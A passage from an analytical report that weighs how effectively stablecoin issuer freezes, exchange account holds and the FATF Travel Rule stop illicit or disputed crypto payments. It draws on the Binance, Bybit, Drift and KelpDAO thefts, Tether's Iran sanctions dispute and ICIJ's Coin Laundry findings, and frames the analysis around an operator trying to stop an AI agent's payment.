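Some freezes stop no money. Wu and colleagues found that at least 7.3 percent of the USDT addresses and 18.7 percent of the USDC addresses in their filtered set were already empty when the freeze took effect. BlockSec puts the share for USDT in 2025 at 33.7 percent. Its data consist mostly of Tron addresses and, unlike Wu and colleagues' set, include addresses that may never have held any USDT.

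Monteoliva gives the highest figure, over 6,000 empty addresses out of more than 8,000, but elsewhere counts 7,107 addresses with frozen assets. The two numbers can't both be right. If Monteoliva checked some balances after Tether had burned the tokens, addresses that held tokens when they were frozen would look empty.

An empty address is weak evidence that its owner escaped a freeze, because the owner may have spent the money years earlier for unrelated reasons. BlockSec suggests that Tether freezes empty wallets because they are part of an investigation and someone might use them again. Freezing them may be worthwhile, but it recovers no money. An operator trying to stop an agent's payment would need to know what share of the targeted money the issuer caught, which can't be calculated from a count of empty addresses.

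### Tether's own totals

In November 2026, Tether's chief executive, Paolo Ardoino, said the company had frozen more than $7 billion linked to crime, in 73 countries and with over 360 law enforcement agencies, according to the Korean news report *테더·트론·체이널리시스, 신고 기다리지 않고 트론 USDT 범죄자금 선제 동결한다* (채, 2026). The total is more than twice AMLBot's, but it covers a period almost a year longer and includes the months in which Tether froze USDT from the Binance theft. It may also cover earlier years and other blockchains. The claim is therefore plausible, though "linked to crime" is Tether's own classification.

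Ardoino gave the total when Tether, Tron and the tracing firm Chainalysis announced a Digital Crime Task Force on November 12. The three companies plan to look for criminal use of USDT on Tron without waiting for victims to report it, and to freeze the money before criminals can move it. Chainalysis supplies investigators, blockchain data and AI tools, and Tether carries out the freezes. The task force also takes tips and freeze requests directly from police.

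The new group replaces the T3 Financial Crime Unit, and Chainalysis takes the place of TRM Labs. T3 had frozen over $300 million by October 2025, according to BlockSec. T3 closed at the end of August 2026, and 채 cites a Bloomberg report in which unnamed people blamed slow responses and poor coordination. The new group has made shorter delays its priority, but its announcement included no independently verified results and no timetable.

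### The dispute over Iran

On September 28, 2026, the Democratic staff of the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations accused Tether of letting Iran use USDT to get around sanctions. The Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal's *Blumenthal Releases PSI Report Detailing how Lutnick-Linked Crypto Firm Tether Props Up* (2026) reports that 84 percent of the 846 wallets the staff studied had dealt exclusively or almost exclusively in USDT. Authorities had sanctioned or tried to seize these wallets because of links to Iran and its allies. The Block's *Tether’s USDT at center of Iran’s shadow banking network* (2026) puts the share at 87 percent for the 757 wallets that the staff connected to terrorist financing.

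These percentages show what the listed wallets used, but they are weak evidence of how well Tether polices USDT. USDT is the largest dollar stablecoin, and the investigators attributed Iran's preference for it to its ease of trading and wide use on Iranian exchanges. The sample may also overrepresent USDT, because a seizure order is more useful against a token that a company can freeze than against bitcoin.

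The criticism of Tether's timing bears more directly on how well freezes work. Senate Democratic staff say Tether did not consistently freeze wallets that counter-terrorism agencies had designated before 2024, and that it still fails to act on clearly suspicious wallets unless an authority has named them. Their clearest example is 39 addresses linked to Tawfiq al-Law, whom the US later sanctioned for supporting Hezbollah. EconoTimes' *Senate Democratic Staff Cite More Than $34.6 Million in USDT Outflows* (2026) reports that Israel published a seizure notice for the addresses in June 2023. Tether froze five of them before March 2024 and the other 34 that month. The staff calculate that more than $34.6 million left the wallets after the notice.

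Tether replied on the day of the report that it was committed to cooperating with the US government. *Tether USDT aids Iran funding, Senate report says* (Shah, 2026) quotes Ardoino as saying that USDT "is not a haven" for sanctioned actors, terrorists or criminals. The company said it had supported the freezing of nearly $550 million in Iran-linked USDT in 2026, though The Block describes the same sum as covering the past year.

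Both claims can be true, because Tether may have acted too late in 2023 and still frozen $550 million in 2026. Nobody knows what share of Iran's USDT the $550 million represents, because there is no reliable total for the money that got through.

Ardoino added two figures on October 19, both of which EconoTimes calls unverified. He said that since 2023 Tether's freezes and formal designations by the US or Israel had been four weeks apart on average, presumably with the freeze first. He also said that in 99 percent of cases Tether had frozen addresses before Chainalysis identified them. An average can include long delays in particular cases, and the length of a delay depends on the starting date. Tether's last freezes look timely when measured from March 26, 2024, when the US sanctioned al-Law, but they came about nine months after the Israeli notice.

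Some evidence favours Tether. BlockSec found that Tether had frozen 17 addresses linked to Hamas before the matching seizure orders became public. The staff's strongest evidence also predates Tether's decision in December 2023 to freeze every address on the US sanctions list, although the 34 addresses stayed unfrozen for about three months after that decision.

### What the events leave out

The freeze events do not show how much criminal money went unfrozen. Among about 55 million addresses that had moved USDT or USDC on Ethereum by August 2025, Juvinski and colleagues identified 363,887 as malicious or suspicious. Wu and colleagues' unfiltered count of frozen addresses over nearly the same period is less than 1 percent of that number. The comparison is crude, since many suspicious addresses hold little money and some are probably innocent, but it suggests that issuers do not freeze most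 of the addresses that investigators distrust.

The ledger also doesn't show how long an issuer took to decide. It records when a freeze took effect, but not when a victim called the police or when the police wrote to Tether. Researchers can measure the delay only where a public notice gives them a starting date. Monteoliva did this for addresses on the US sanctions list and found that issuers froze most of the addresses they acted on within a day. A few freezes took months or years, and Circle was generally much faster than Tether. Sanctioned addresses are a small and unusual group, so these times may not apply to an ordinary theft or a disputed payment.

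The reason for a freeze is the hardest thing to check, because the freeze event records only an address. Wu and colleagues report that more than 94 percent of the freezes they studied had no matching public listing by OFAC, the US sanctions office. The share is nearer 98 percent by their own address counts, since 41 of the 2,113 addresses were listed. They linked another 139 addresses to public court records and 461 to behaviour typical of phishing. That leaves about 1,470 addresses, or 70 percent, with no public explanation.

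A freeze without a matching listing isn't necessarily arbitrary. The issuer may have acted on a sealed warrant or a request from police outside the United States, neither of which would appear in the American records that Wu and colleagues searched. Monteoliva counts a freeze as proactive whenever the address isn't on the sanctions list, even if Circle blocked it under a court order. The finding that 97 percent of Circle's freezes were proactive therefore doesn't show that Circle broke its policy of waiting for legal compulsion.

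Monteoliva also reports that Tether and Circle had each frozen only 16 addresses on the sanctions list and missed at least 55, which would undercut Tether's stated policy of freezing all of them. Tether's figure looks too low, because Wu and colleagues matched 26 frozen USDT addresses to the list on Ethereum alone, and BlockSec writes that Tether blocked all 161 addresses then on the list when it adopted the policy. The sources disagree even though these freezes should be the easiest to check, since both the list and the contract events are public. To check a freeze that followed a private request, an outsider would need the request itself, which usually only the issuer and the requesting agency have.

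## What happened to stolen funds: Binance, Bybit and the thefts of April 2026

The victim of a large theft knows roughly how much it lost, a figure that is missing for the freeze events. Such a theft is also the closest thing to a full test of outside controls, because the holder is hostile and issuers, exchanges, tracing firms and police all act at once. In the largest one, on October 29, 2026, someone took about $6.4 billion from Binance, the world's biggest cryptocurrency exchange. Issuers and others froze a little under half of it. Five weeks later, Binance announced that it had recovered $28 million.

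US authorities blame North Korean hackers, and three tracing firms reached the same conclusion. North Korea denies involvement, according to AsiaOne's *North Korean launderers turn to little-known crypto services to move Binance haul* (2026).

### The night of October 29

Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026) gives the fullest timeline of the freezes, citing a count by the tracing firm TRM Labs. All times are in UTC.

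| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 20:05 | Money starts leaving Binance's wallets on ten blockchains, most of it within about 20 minutes |
| 20:24 | The thief makes the main sweep |
| 21:01 | Tether freezes 971.1 million USDT in the main receiving wallet |
| 21:04 | Circle freezes 823 million USDC |
| 22:01 | Ripple freezes 40.5 million of its dollar token, RLUSD |
| 22:10 | World Liberty Financial freezes 27.8 million of its dollar token, USD1 |
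| 00:08 | The Security Council of Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, forces about $30 million out of the thief's wallet |
| 00:30 | TRM Labs counts $2.7 billion frozen |

Tether's first large freeze therefore came 37 minutes after the main sweep and 56 minutes after the first withdrawals. Chainalysis' *The $6.4 Billion Binance Exploit* (2026) reports that the freezes had started "by" 5:14 pm Eastern (21:14 UTC). That is 13 minutes later than the time TRM Labs gives, though "by" allows for an earlier start.

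Tether kept freezing funds after 21:01 and had frozen about $1.77 billion by half past midnight, by TRM Labs' count. The thief was also still taking new money as it arrived at a Binance wallet. *Binance’s $6.4 billion hack* (2026), a newsletter post by crypto research regulation lab, lists six further sweeps, the last at 23:56.

First Digital froze its dollar token, FDUSD. The lending platform Aave froze the markets the thief had used, and the exchange Coinbase blocked transactions involving the compromised wallets.

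Binance also halted withdrawals, which hurt its own customers. Novaknown reports that traders who had borrowed to bet on prices lost their positions because they couldn't add collateral while deposits were frozen. *Binance lifts crypto withdrawal freeze as '$6.3bn theft recovery complete'* (Cabral, 2026) reported the end of the withdrawal freeze on November 27, four weeks after the theft.

### Reconciling the totals

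Published figures for the frozen money run from $2.54 billion to about $3 billion. Much of the difference is a matter of timing.

| Whose figure | When counted | Stolen | Frozen | Share frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binance | October 29, 23:35 UTC | $6.3 billion | $2.54 billion | 40% |
| TRM Labs | October 30, 00:30 UTC | $6.36 billion | $2.7 billion | 42% |
| Chainalysis | October 30 | $6.4 billion | $2.8 billion | 44% |
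| Binance | October 30, 19:33 UTC | $6.3 billion | About $3 billion | 48% |
| Elliptic | November 20 | $6.43 billion | $2.85 billion | 44% |

The latest count, from another tracing firm, Elliptic, is lower than the one Binance gave three weeks earlier. EconoTimes' *Binance Says Partners Froze About $3 Billion in Stolen Assets After Hack* (2026) notes that Binance's tally combines the work of several partners. Binance may have counted assets that Elliptic doesn't regard as frozen, or the frozen coins that aren't tied to the dollar may have lost value in the meantime. By either count, the thief kept control of more than half the money.

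The estimates of the loss are closer together. Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026) attributes the gaps between the estimates from Elliptic, TRM Labs and Binance to different ways of valuing the coins. EconoTimes' *Chainalysis Tracks Binance Theft Funds Through Tron DeFi* (2026) gives an outlying Chainalysis estimate of $5.912 billion at the time of the theft, but Chainalysis' own account gives $6.4 billion.

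Tether's chief executive announced on the night that the company had frozen more than $1.567 billion, and TRM Labs later counted about $200 million more. Circle announced freezes of about $825 million, which matches TRM Labs' count.

### Tokens with an issuer and coins without one

The share varied greatly by kind of asset. TRM Labs' figures can be used to estimate the share of issuer-controlled tokens that the issuers stopped. The third column below gives the amounts that Novaknown reports the thief sold or otherwise put where nobody had frozen them.

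| Token | Frozen | Not frozen | Share frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| USDC | $825 million | None reported | Nearly all |
| USDT | $1,770 million | $385 million to $685 million | 72% to 82% |
| RLUSD | $40.5 million | $48 million | 46% |
| USD1 | $27.8 million | None reported | Nearly all |
| Total | $2,663 million | $433 million to $733 million | 78% to 86% |

The USDT percentage is a range because some of the 300 million USDT that ended up in a lending platform on Tron may not have been USDT when it left Binance. According to Chainalysis, the thief had been buying stablecoins there with Tron's native coin. The lower percentage includes all 300 million as stolen USDT, and the higher one includes none of it. FDUSD is missing from the table because no source gives an amount for it.

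In this case, the thief was moving the funds into a token that Tether can freeze. But the tokens then sat in a pool with other people's deposits, so Tether could freeze them only by freezing those deposits too.

Less than 1 percent of the stolen native coins, by value, was stopped. TRM Labs valued the bitcoin and ether in the thief's hands at about $2.4 billion, but roughly $330 million of that was ether the thief had obtained with stolen USDT. The thief also took 233 million XRP, the native coin of the XRP Ledger, worth about $296 million. Excluding the ether obtained with USDT and including the XRP, the thief stole around $2.4 billion of native coins. Only 8,426 ether on Arbitrum, worth about $20 million, was stopped.

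The power to freeze funds is narrow. Ripple could freeze RLUSD, which it issues, but not the XRP, although the public closely associates that coin with the company. Novaknown reported two days after the theft that the XRP was still in the thief's address, though the thief could have moved it at any time.

### The price of leaving freezable tokens

The thief expected the freezes and, according to Chainalysis, sent $500 million of stablecoins to a wallet used only to exchange them for something no issuer could freeze. In nearly 20 minutes the thief swapped $325 million of them for $285 million of ether. Ten minutes later the thief dispersed the remaining $175 million, but the newsletter reports that the issuers froze it.

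The thief lost $40 million, or 12.3 percent, on the swap. TRM Labs' figures imply the same loss, since the thief paid an average of roughly $2,650 each for about 122,300 ether when the market price was between $2,300 and $2,350. By another route, the thief converted 60 million USDT into about 19,760 ether worth about $46 million, a loss of about 23 percent.

Selling at a 12.3 percent discount is rational for anyone who thinks the chance of a freeze is above 12.3 percent. If a holder of $100 in USDT expects a 50 percent chance of losing it all, the tokens are worth only $50 to that holder, who gains by swapping them for $87.70 in ether. The discount therefore reflects what buyers charged rather than how much the thief feared a freeze, and the thief would probably have accepted a much larger one.

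Escaping Tether accounts for only part of the 12.3 percent. As the newsletter points out, the price also reflects the urgency and size of the trade and the risk of dealing with that seller. Anyone who sold $325 million of tokens in 20 minutes would get a poor price, even if their ownership was undisputed.

Bitquery, a blockchain data company whose analysis Novaknown cites, estimates that the thief lost about $119 million to bad prices, presumably across a wider set of trades. Arbitrage traders and automated bots collected about half of this, while the firms that filled the orders kept $6.7 million. The $119 million is under 2 percent of the stolen total.

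These buyers received stolen USDT minutes after the theft. TRM Labs, which sells real-time address checks, argues that checking the seller's address this way could have warned them. Whether such firms had a legal duty to refuse the trade is unsettled, and it may depend on where they operate. If they had refused, the thief would have had to accept a worse price or would have held more USDT when Tether imposed its freeze.

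A smaller holder in less of a hurry would lose far less. The contractor from the earlier example could exchange $200,000 in USDT for ether in an ordinary trade at close to the market price. Even at the thief's discount, the contractor would keep about $175,000, well above the $120,000 the job cost.

Leaving USDT also exposed the thief to changes in the price of ether. Elliptic's figures for mid-November imply a price of about $1,760, roughly a quarter below the price on the night of the theft. By then, the ether that had cost $325 million in USDT was worth about $215 million. That loss was bad luck rather than a feature of the controls, since the price could equally have risen.

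### What had come back by December

Radar Digital's November 22 article distinguishes frozen money from returned money, which many reports of the theft did not. Elliptic's $2.85 billion figure covers assets that had been blocked or seized. It was unclear whether any of that money had been returned to Binance by the article's date.

SomaXBT, an independent investigator, estimated that $32 million had been recovered. That figure referred to coins that Arbitrum's council had forcibly moved out of the thief's wallet. Neither the thief nor Binance held the coins, which the council said were still locked and could be released only by a vote of Arbitrum's governing body.

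The first confirmed return came on December 2, when Binance announced that it had received 27,824,039 USD1. The Korea Daily's *Binance hack recovery* (2026) explains that BitGo, which issues USD1 for World Liberty Financial, used powers in the token's contract to transfer the frozen tokens without the holder's consent. This was a complete recall, 34 days after the theft, but it returned 1 percent of the frozen money and 0.4 percent of what the thief took.

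Neither Tether nor Circle can move frozen tokens directly. White (2026), in *It’s always North Korea*, wrote the day after the theft that both companies could burn and reissue them, and that Binance would almost certainly recover about $2.4 billion in USDT and USDC. The prediction is reasonable for USDT, given Tether's record of reissuing tokens. But according to BlockSec, six to 18 months usually pass between freeze and burn, which would put the return between April 2027 and April 2028. An undisputed victim and a court order might shorten the wait.

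White's description doesn't fit USDC, which has no function for burning a holder's tokens. The $825 million may well be returned, but that depends on a legal and technical arrangement that Circle has not had to make for such a sum before.

White also warned that about $600 million, frozen by various protocols, might end up out of reach of both the thief and Binance. That figure is Binance's later total of $3 billion minus the issuers' early total of $2.4 billion. Using TRM Labs' fuller count of $2.6 billion in USDT and USDC leaves about $400 million, some of it in RLUSD, USD1 and FDUSD, which also have issuers. Some money could still be stuck permanently, but probably less than White thought.

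Much of the unfrozen money was still at addresses linked to the theft. Elliptic calculated on November 20 that these addresses held $2.35 billion, mostly in ether and bitcoin. None of the 18,270 bitcoin taken directly from Binance had moved. The thief had started moving the ether, though, and between November 17 and 20 emptied five of the nine largest ether wallets, sending about $860 million mostly to new addresses.

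By November 20, Elliptic had counted $149 million of the stolen money passing through services that obscure its origin. A week later the count was $342 million, still only about 5 percent of the theft. Chainalysis and Elliptic also estimated that more than $600 million had gone through an exchange service that doesn't check identities, though Elliptic cautioned that some of the money may have passed through more than once. The FBI had published the thief's addresses on October 31 and asked this service, among others, to block them. The service says it doesn't censor transactions, and one of its founders argued that criminals would find another exchange if it closed.

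Elliptic saw few signs that the thief had turned the coins into ordinary cash. Ari Redbord of TRM Labs told Reuters that cashing out could take months or years, and that "they don't have to get a lot off" for the theft to pay. The full sum is about a sixth of North Korea's estimated annual output. Freezing 44 percent of a theft can save the victim billions of dollars and still leave the thief with a large profit.

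Binance uses "recovery" loosely. On October 30 it told CBS News that it had "begun recovering affected assets for users" (*How hard is it to recover the $6.3 billion hackers stole*, 2026). Cabral's headline four weeks later quoted the recovery as complete, several days before the first stolen tokens came back. At that point Binance had only replaced the missing assets. It had done so by November 13 with its own money and two insurance funds, which made customers whole and transferred the loss to Binance.

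### Bybit, February 2025

The previous record theft, from the exchange Bybit, had a much worse result. Hackers took about $1.5 billion on or about February 21, 2025, according to the FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025). The FBI attributed the theft to TraderTraitor, the group that investigators later blamed for the Binance theft. When the FBI published its notice five days after the Bybit theft, the hackers had already converted some of the money into bitcoin and other assets spread across thousands of addresses.

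Almost all of the stolen money was ether. Novaknown reports that companies froze about $43 million, or 3 percent, and that investigators could later no longer trace more than $1 billion. In the Binance case, by contrast, most of the unfrozen money was still traceable three weeks after the theft.

Novaknown argues that the difference between 3 percent and 42 percent arose because Binance lost more tokens with an issuer, not because of the response. The breakdown by token supports this, since the native coins stolen from Binance fared no better than those stolen from Bybit, even though the alarm was just as strong and hundreds of millions of dollars' worth sat untouched for weeks.

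### Drift and KelpDAO, April 2026

On April 1, 2026, hackers took $285 million from Drift, a trading platform. The theft lasted about 12 minutes, according to TRM Labs' *North Korea Stole 76% of All Crypto Hack Value in 2026* (2026), which attributes both of that month's large thefts to North Korea.

Much of the money passed through USDC, but Circle did not block it. BlockEden.xyz (2026), a blockchain infrastructure company, writes that hundreds of millions of dollars moved between blockchains on Circle's own transfer service and Circle did not intervene. It contrasts this with Circle's recent freeze of 16 businesses' wallets in a civil lawsuit, and reports that critics have concluded that Circle acts for lawyers but not for robbery victims.

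Two days after the theft, the pseudonymous investigator ZachXBT alleged that Circle could have intervened but chose not to in at least 15 cases since 2022, which he said amounted to more than $420 million in compliance failures. That is about four times what AMLBot found Circle had frozen from 2023 to 2025, though the periods differ and the $420 million is one critic's count.

Both cases are consistent with Circle's rule of freezing funds only when legally compelled, because a court had ordered one freeze and nobody with authority had ordered the other in time. But the rule did little for Drift's customers. An issuer that waits for an order will nearly always act too late when a theft takes 12 minutes, unless an authority can issue the order within the hour.

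Tether took advantage of the episode. Kubinec (2026), in *Tether extends $127.5 million in funding to crypto platform Drift*, reports that Tether offered the funding while critics were attacking Circle, its main rival. The funding equals about 45 percent of the loss and may help Drift's customers, but it doesn't recover any of the stolen money.

On April 18, hackers took $292 million from another platform, KelpDAO. A freeze on Arbitrum stopped $75 million of this, about 26 percent. The hackers then laundered proceeds that had not been frozen.

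### Asset type or speed

The five results are as follows. "Issuer tokens" and "native coins" are the two parts of the Binance theft for which the figures allow an estimate.

| Theft | Size | First large freeze | Share frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binance, issuer tokens | $3.1 billion to $3.4 billion | 37 minutes after the main sweep | 78% to 86% |
| Binance, native coins | About $2.4 billion | Nearly four hours, on Arbitrum only | Under 1% |
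| Bybit, almost all ether | $1.5 billion | Not reported | About 3% |
| Drift, largely through USDC | $285 million | Circle did not act in time | No figure reported |
| KelpDAO | $292 million | Not reported | About 26% |

In the Binance theft, the thief, the victim and the alarm were the same for every asset, so the gap between roughly 80 percent and under 1 percent is good evidence that asset type matters most. Asset type also explains what happened to the funds stolen from Bybit.

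USDC's freeze function and Circle's policy were the same in October and April, so they can't explain why Circle responded differently to the Binance and Drift thefts. After the Binance theft, Circle froze $823 million within 40 minutes, before the thief had converted any of it, and cited coordination with law enforcement. It did not stop any of the money stolen from Drift. This is most likely because Binance and the US government asked for help at once in October, while nobody with comparable authority did so in April. The Binance theft also drew more attention because it was much larger, at $6.4 billion compared with $285 million.

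So the type of asset limits how much an issuer can stop, and the response determines how much it does stop. In the Binance theft, instantly freezing every stolen token that had an issuer would have caught 49 to 54 percent of the funds, seven to 12 percentage points more than the 42 percent that TRM Labs counted. If Tether and Circle had not acted, the thief would have kept control of nearly all of that 42 percent.

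It is harder to estimate how quickly the thief would have moved that money. The thief converted $325 million in about 20 minutes, or $16 million a minute. At that pace, another hour's delay would have let the thief convert nearly $1 billion more. But the thief hadn't converted the roughly $800 million that Tether froze after 21:01, some of it probably hours after the theft, so finding buyers seems to have limited the thief as much as time did. Among the smaller issuers' coins, the thief sold more than half of the RLUSD before Ripple's freeze at 22:01 but apparently still held the USD1 nine minutes later.

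A native coin has no issuer, but someone with emergency powers over the network where it is held may still be able to move it. Arbitrum's council could move ether on Arbitrum, which is where KelpDAO's 26 percent came from, but nobody could do the same to ether on Ethereum itself.

### From thefts to an agent's payments

As in the thefts, issuers could freeze the stablecoins in the agent's million dollars but not the ether. The response times are a much weaker guide to the agent's case. Binance lost billions of dollars in 20 minutes and knew within the hour, but a payment the operator has authorized the agent to make is signed with the right key and may look ordinary in size. An operator who reviews payments once a week could discover a bad one seven days late, when Tether's 37-minute response time would hardly matter. The contractor could by then have exchanged the USDT without rushing or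 accepting a 12 percent discount. The $200,000 is also much easier to move, and would take less than a second at the Binance thief's average pace.

A theft also has a victim who complains, publishes addresses and can show that the money was taken without permission. An agent, by contrast, may pay a willing supplier for work that satisfies both sides. If the work harms someone else, that person may not know about the payment, and the supplier has no reason to report it. In that case, nobody asks the issuer for a freeze. An operator that does ask has to explain why the issuer should freeze a payment the operator authorized.

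In some ways, an agent's money is easier to stop than stolen funds. The Binance thief controlled every wallet and raced to empty them, whereas an honest contractor may leave the USDT where it is for months. Money in an escrow contract can't move until someone meets the condition, so Circle could take a week to decide about the agent's $300,000 of USDC and still freeze all of it. The Binance thief was also unusually skilled. *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* (TRM Labs, 2026) attributes 100 thefts since 2017, worth $12.8 billion in all, to North Korean hackers. Most people who receive money from an agent will have no such experience.

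If the agent stole the money, these cases apply almost unchanged, because there is a victim with a claim to a known amount, and issuers have acted on such claims before. The victim would still have to notice quickly, and a theft the size of Drift's, let alone one of $200,000, might not get the response that the Binance theft did.

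## Identity checks and account holds at exchanges

Tether and Circle can't freeze bitcoin or ether, but an exchange can once the coins are deposited there. TRM Labs' *2025 TRM Wrapped* (2025) describes a case in Marion County, Florida, where a woman paid a deposit in bitcoin for a rental home that didn't exist. A detective traced the coins from a bitcoin ATM to a suspect's wallet and then to an account at Binance, which blocked them before the suspect could withdraw them. The woman got all her money back. If the suspect had left the coins in a self-custody wallet, the detective could still have traced them but couldn't have prevented the suspect from moving them.

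An exchange could likewise block the $200,000 that the agent has paid into a custodial account. It could also block the contractor's USDT or the ether in the second escrow contract if the recipient deposits them at the exchange. How much this helps depends on whether the recipient needs an exchange and on what the exchange does when the money arrives.

### From deposit to hold

When someone opens an account, the exchange records their name, home address and date of birth and normally checks an identity document. It then gives the customer a deposit address. When a payment arrives there, the exchange adds the amount to the customer's balance in its private records and moves the coins to a large shared wallet. From then on, only the exchange's records show which customer owns what.

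Anyone can send coins to an address, so an exchange can't refuse a deposit, but it can stop the customer from using the money. Exchanges buy screening software from firms such as Chainalysis and TRM Labs, which compares the addresses a payment came from with a database of labelled addresses and produces a risk score. A payment straight from a sanctioned wallet scores high, while money that has passed through several unknown wallets is harder to judge. The labels can also be wrong. Above a certain score, the software alerts an employee, who can clear the deposit, ask the customer to explain it or hold it. The exchange can also refuse a withdrawal or close the account.

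The exchange chooses how sensitive its alerts are, and has to catch dirty money without generating more alerts than its staff can handle. Much of what outsiders know about this work comes from *The Coin Laundry*, a 2025 investigation by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ). A former analyst at the exchange OKX told the reporters that she had a few minutes for each alert and that her colleagues made many mistakes. OKX replied that experienced staff and AI monitoring ensure a thorough review of every alert. Alessio Della Santa, who worked in compliance at Binance until September 2024, described spending time on cases worth $2 or $3.

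An exchange that suspects a transaction is illicit must report it to the authorities. American rules generally give it 30 days to do so for transactions of $2,000 or more and forbid it to tell the customer. The report doesn't stop the money from moving. EconoTimes' *Tether and Circle Froze About $2.4 Billion in Binance Theft Funds* (2026) quotes Ari Redbord of TRM Labs as saying that investigators must use legal channels to get account records and that exchanges may need a warrant before they secure the assets.

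The agent's $200,000 would probably pass all of these checks. The person named on the account is real, and the agent's address has no criminal label for the software to match. Screening can't detect that the operator wants the money back, so the operator would have to ask the exchange to block its own customer.

### The Travel Rule and self-custody wallets

Exchanges get information about addresses from screening, but they rely on the Travel Rule to attach names to a transfer. The rule is a standard set by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that writes the international rules against money laundering. FATF (2026) says that whenever a financial company transfers cryptocurrency, it must obtain, hold and transmit details of the sender and the recipient, immediately and securely.

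The rule works best when a company handles each end of the payment. The sending exchange has checked its customer's name and passes it on, and the receiving exchange can compare the recipient's details with its own records. With a self-custody wallet, no company receives or checks the details at that end.

| Operator's agent pays from | Contractor receives at | Who has checked a name |
|---|---|---|
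| An exchange account | An exchange account | Each exchange has checked its own customer |
| An exchange account | A self-custody wallet | The operator's exchange, for the operator |
| A self-custody wallet | An exchange account | The contractor's exchange, for the contractor |
| A self-custody wallet | A self-custody wallet | Nobody |

In the second row, the exchange can ask the operator who the contractor is, but must take the answer largely on trust. In the last row, no regulated company takes part, so nobody has a duty to report a suspicious payment. If the tokens are stablecoins, their issuer can still freeze them.

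Of the 66 countries that gave FATF a rating, 58 called the risk from direct payments between such wallets high. Only 31 of 133 countries collect and assess data on the size of this market. FATF once tried to measure it but couldn't give definitive figures because the data from different companies disagreed too much.

The European Union has the stricter version of the Travel Rule. Its Regulation 2023/1113 has applied since December 30, 2024, and covers transfers of any size between crypto companies. If a customer moves more than €1,000 to or from a self-custody wallet, the exchange must also assess whether the customer owns the wallet. Exchanges also need a licence under MiCA, and the last transition period for existing companies ended on July 1, 2026. Another regulation will ban anonymous accounts at these companies from July 10, 2027.

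In the United States, the Travel Rule applies to transfers of $3,000 or more. American regulators classify exchanges with money transmitters such as Western Union, which face lower standards than banks. Several agencies supervise banks' controls on money laundering, but a division of the IRS, the tax agency, supervises those of exchanges. ICIJ (2026) reports that IRS staffing for this work has fallen to its lowest level in nearly a decade.

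### How many countries apply the rules

Countries have passed Travel Rule laws faster than they have enforced them. In 2026, 147 of the 205 countries and territories in FATF's network answered its survey. Of the 109 that reported on the Travel Rule, 91 had passed a law, 11 were in the process of passing one, and seven had done neither. The share with a law rose from 73 to 83 percent in a year, partly because fewer countries answered the question. The number with a law rose only from 85 to 91.

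Of those 91 countries, 55 had not yet taken any supervisory or enforcement action over the Travel Rule. That is 60 percent, though FATF calls it "almost half" in its summary. The other 36 had taken some action to apply their laws. FATF suggests that many of the laws are too new for supervisors to have acted on them.

There is a similar gap in licensing. Of 130 countries that don't ban these companies outright, 95 require them to be licensed or registered, but only 76 have licensed or registered one. The countries reported these figures themselves, and some answers look confused, with a few countries saying they had inspected companies but never licensed any. FATF's formal assessments are less favourable, with satisfactory licensing rules in only 59 of 149 countries.

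Another 21 countries ban cryptocurrency companies completely, and 16 of them reported acting against illegal operators. An unenforced ban may make an agent's payment harder to stop, because customers keep using companies that no supervisor has inspected.

A count of countries also doesn't show how much money the rules cover. One large exchange in a lax country can serve customers all over the world, and only about a third of the countries that answered FATF's question about this require some foreign companies to get a local licence. FATF also describes offshore companies that trade for their own customers through an account at a supervised exchange. This can be legitimate, but the exchange may then know the name of the offshore company and not of the person whose money it is. If that person were the agent's contractor, the operator would have to ask the offshore company to find out.

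### What the "Coin Laundry" reporters found

Even a supervised exchange may let suspicious money through. Binance pleaded guilty in the United States in November 2023 to operating without basic safeguards against money laundering. Federal investigators said its accounts had handled more than $250 million in transactions for Hydra Market, a Russian criminal marketplace. Binance agreed to pay $4.3 billion and accepted two outside monitors. OKX pleaded guilty in February 2025 to operating an unlicensed money transmitter and agreed to pay more than $504 million and retain a compliance consultant.

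Over ten months, ICIJ and 37 media partners in 35 countries collected hundreds of addresses linked to criminals and traced tens of thousands of transactions. Their main test case was Huione Group, a Cambodian financial company that Chinese crime gangs used to launder money from scams and human trafficking.

ICIJ traced USDT from three addresses that Huione used and had published in its own financial reports. The money went to 2,697 deposit addresses at Binance and 32,384 at OKX. To confirm that these belonged to the exchanges' customers, ICIJ checked that each address sent at least 99 percent of its outgoing funds to the exchanges' shared wallets. It then compared those wallets with lists the exchanges publish to prove their reserves.

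| | Binance | OKX |
|---|---|---|
| Period examined | July 13, 2024 to July 17, 2025 | February 24 to July 22, 2025 |
| USDT received from Huione | At least $408 million | At least $226 million |
| Received after the US warning of May 1, 2025 | At least $77 million | At least $161 million |

The US Treasury's FinCEN bureau named Huione a "primary money laundering concern". ICIJ concludes that Huione's payments to customers at the exchanges continued unabated after this warning. Based on its totals, payments to OKX customers appear to have risen from about $1 million a day before the warning to about $1.9 million a day afterwards. The average at Binance fell slightly, from about $1.1 million a day to $1 million.

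These figures are minimums for the money that arrived from Huione, and some of that money may have been legitimate. They also don't show what the exchanges did with it. An exchange's internal records are private, so Binance could in principle have blocked all of these deposits. ICIJ thinks it unlikely that either exchange blocked many, because Huione kept sending. That inference is reasonable, since a customer losing $1 million a day to blocked deposits would usually stop sending them.

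Binance replied that it can't prevent deposits, that it investigates users who deal with Huione and that it employs over 1,280 people in security and compliance. It didn't say whether it had blocked any of the money. OKX said it had restricted relevant accounts before the warning in May. OKX paused all dealings with Huione only after the Treasury had finalized its rule against the company on October 14 and ICIJ had sent OKX detailed questions.

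An exchange can monitor an account for months without blocking it. Carrissa Weber, a Canadian, lost more than $25,000 to a scam that began with a message in March 2025. Most of the money from the wallets she paid went to two accounts at OKX. The exchange said it had kept both under enhanced monitoring since November 2024, but it did not block them until October 2025.

The thieves who stole ether from Bybit in February 2025 exchanged much of it for bitcoin through THORChain, a service that swaps one cryptocurrency for another. During the ten days this took, five Binance deposit addresses received more than $900 million in ether from THORChain, according to the tracing firm ChainArgos. There is no evidence that the thieves controlled these accounts, and the ether had probably changed owners in the swap. THORChain said the accounts appeared to belong to traders who couldn't have known where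 the coins came from. ChainArgos's chief executive, Jonathan Reiter, argued that even a bad screening tool would have spotted the pattern. But the thieves already had their bitcoin, so if Binance had blocked the ether, the traders would have borne the loss.

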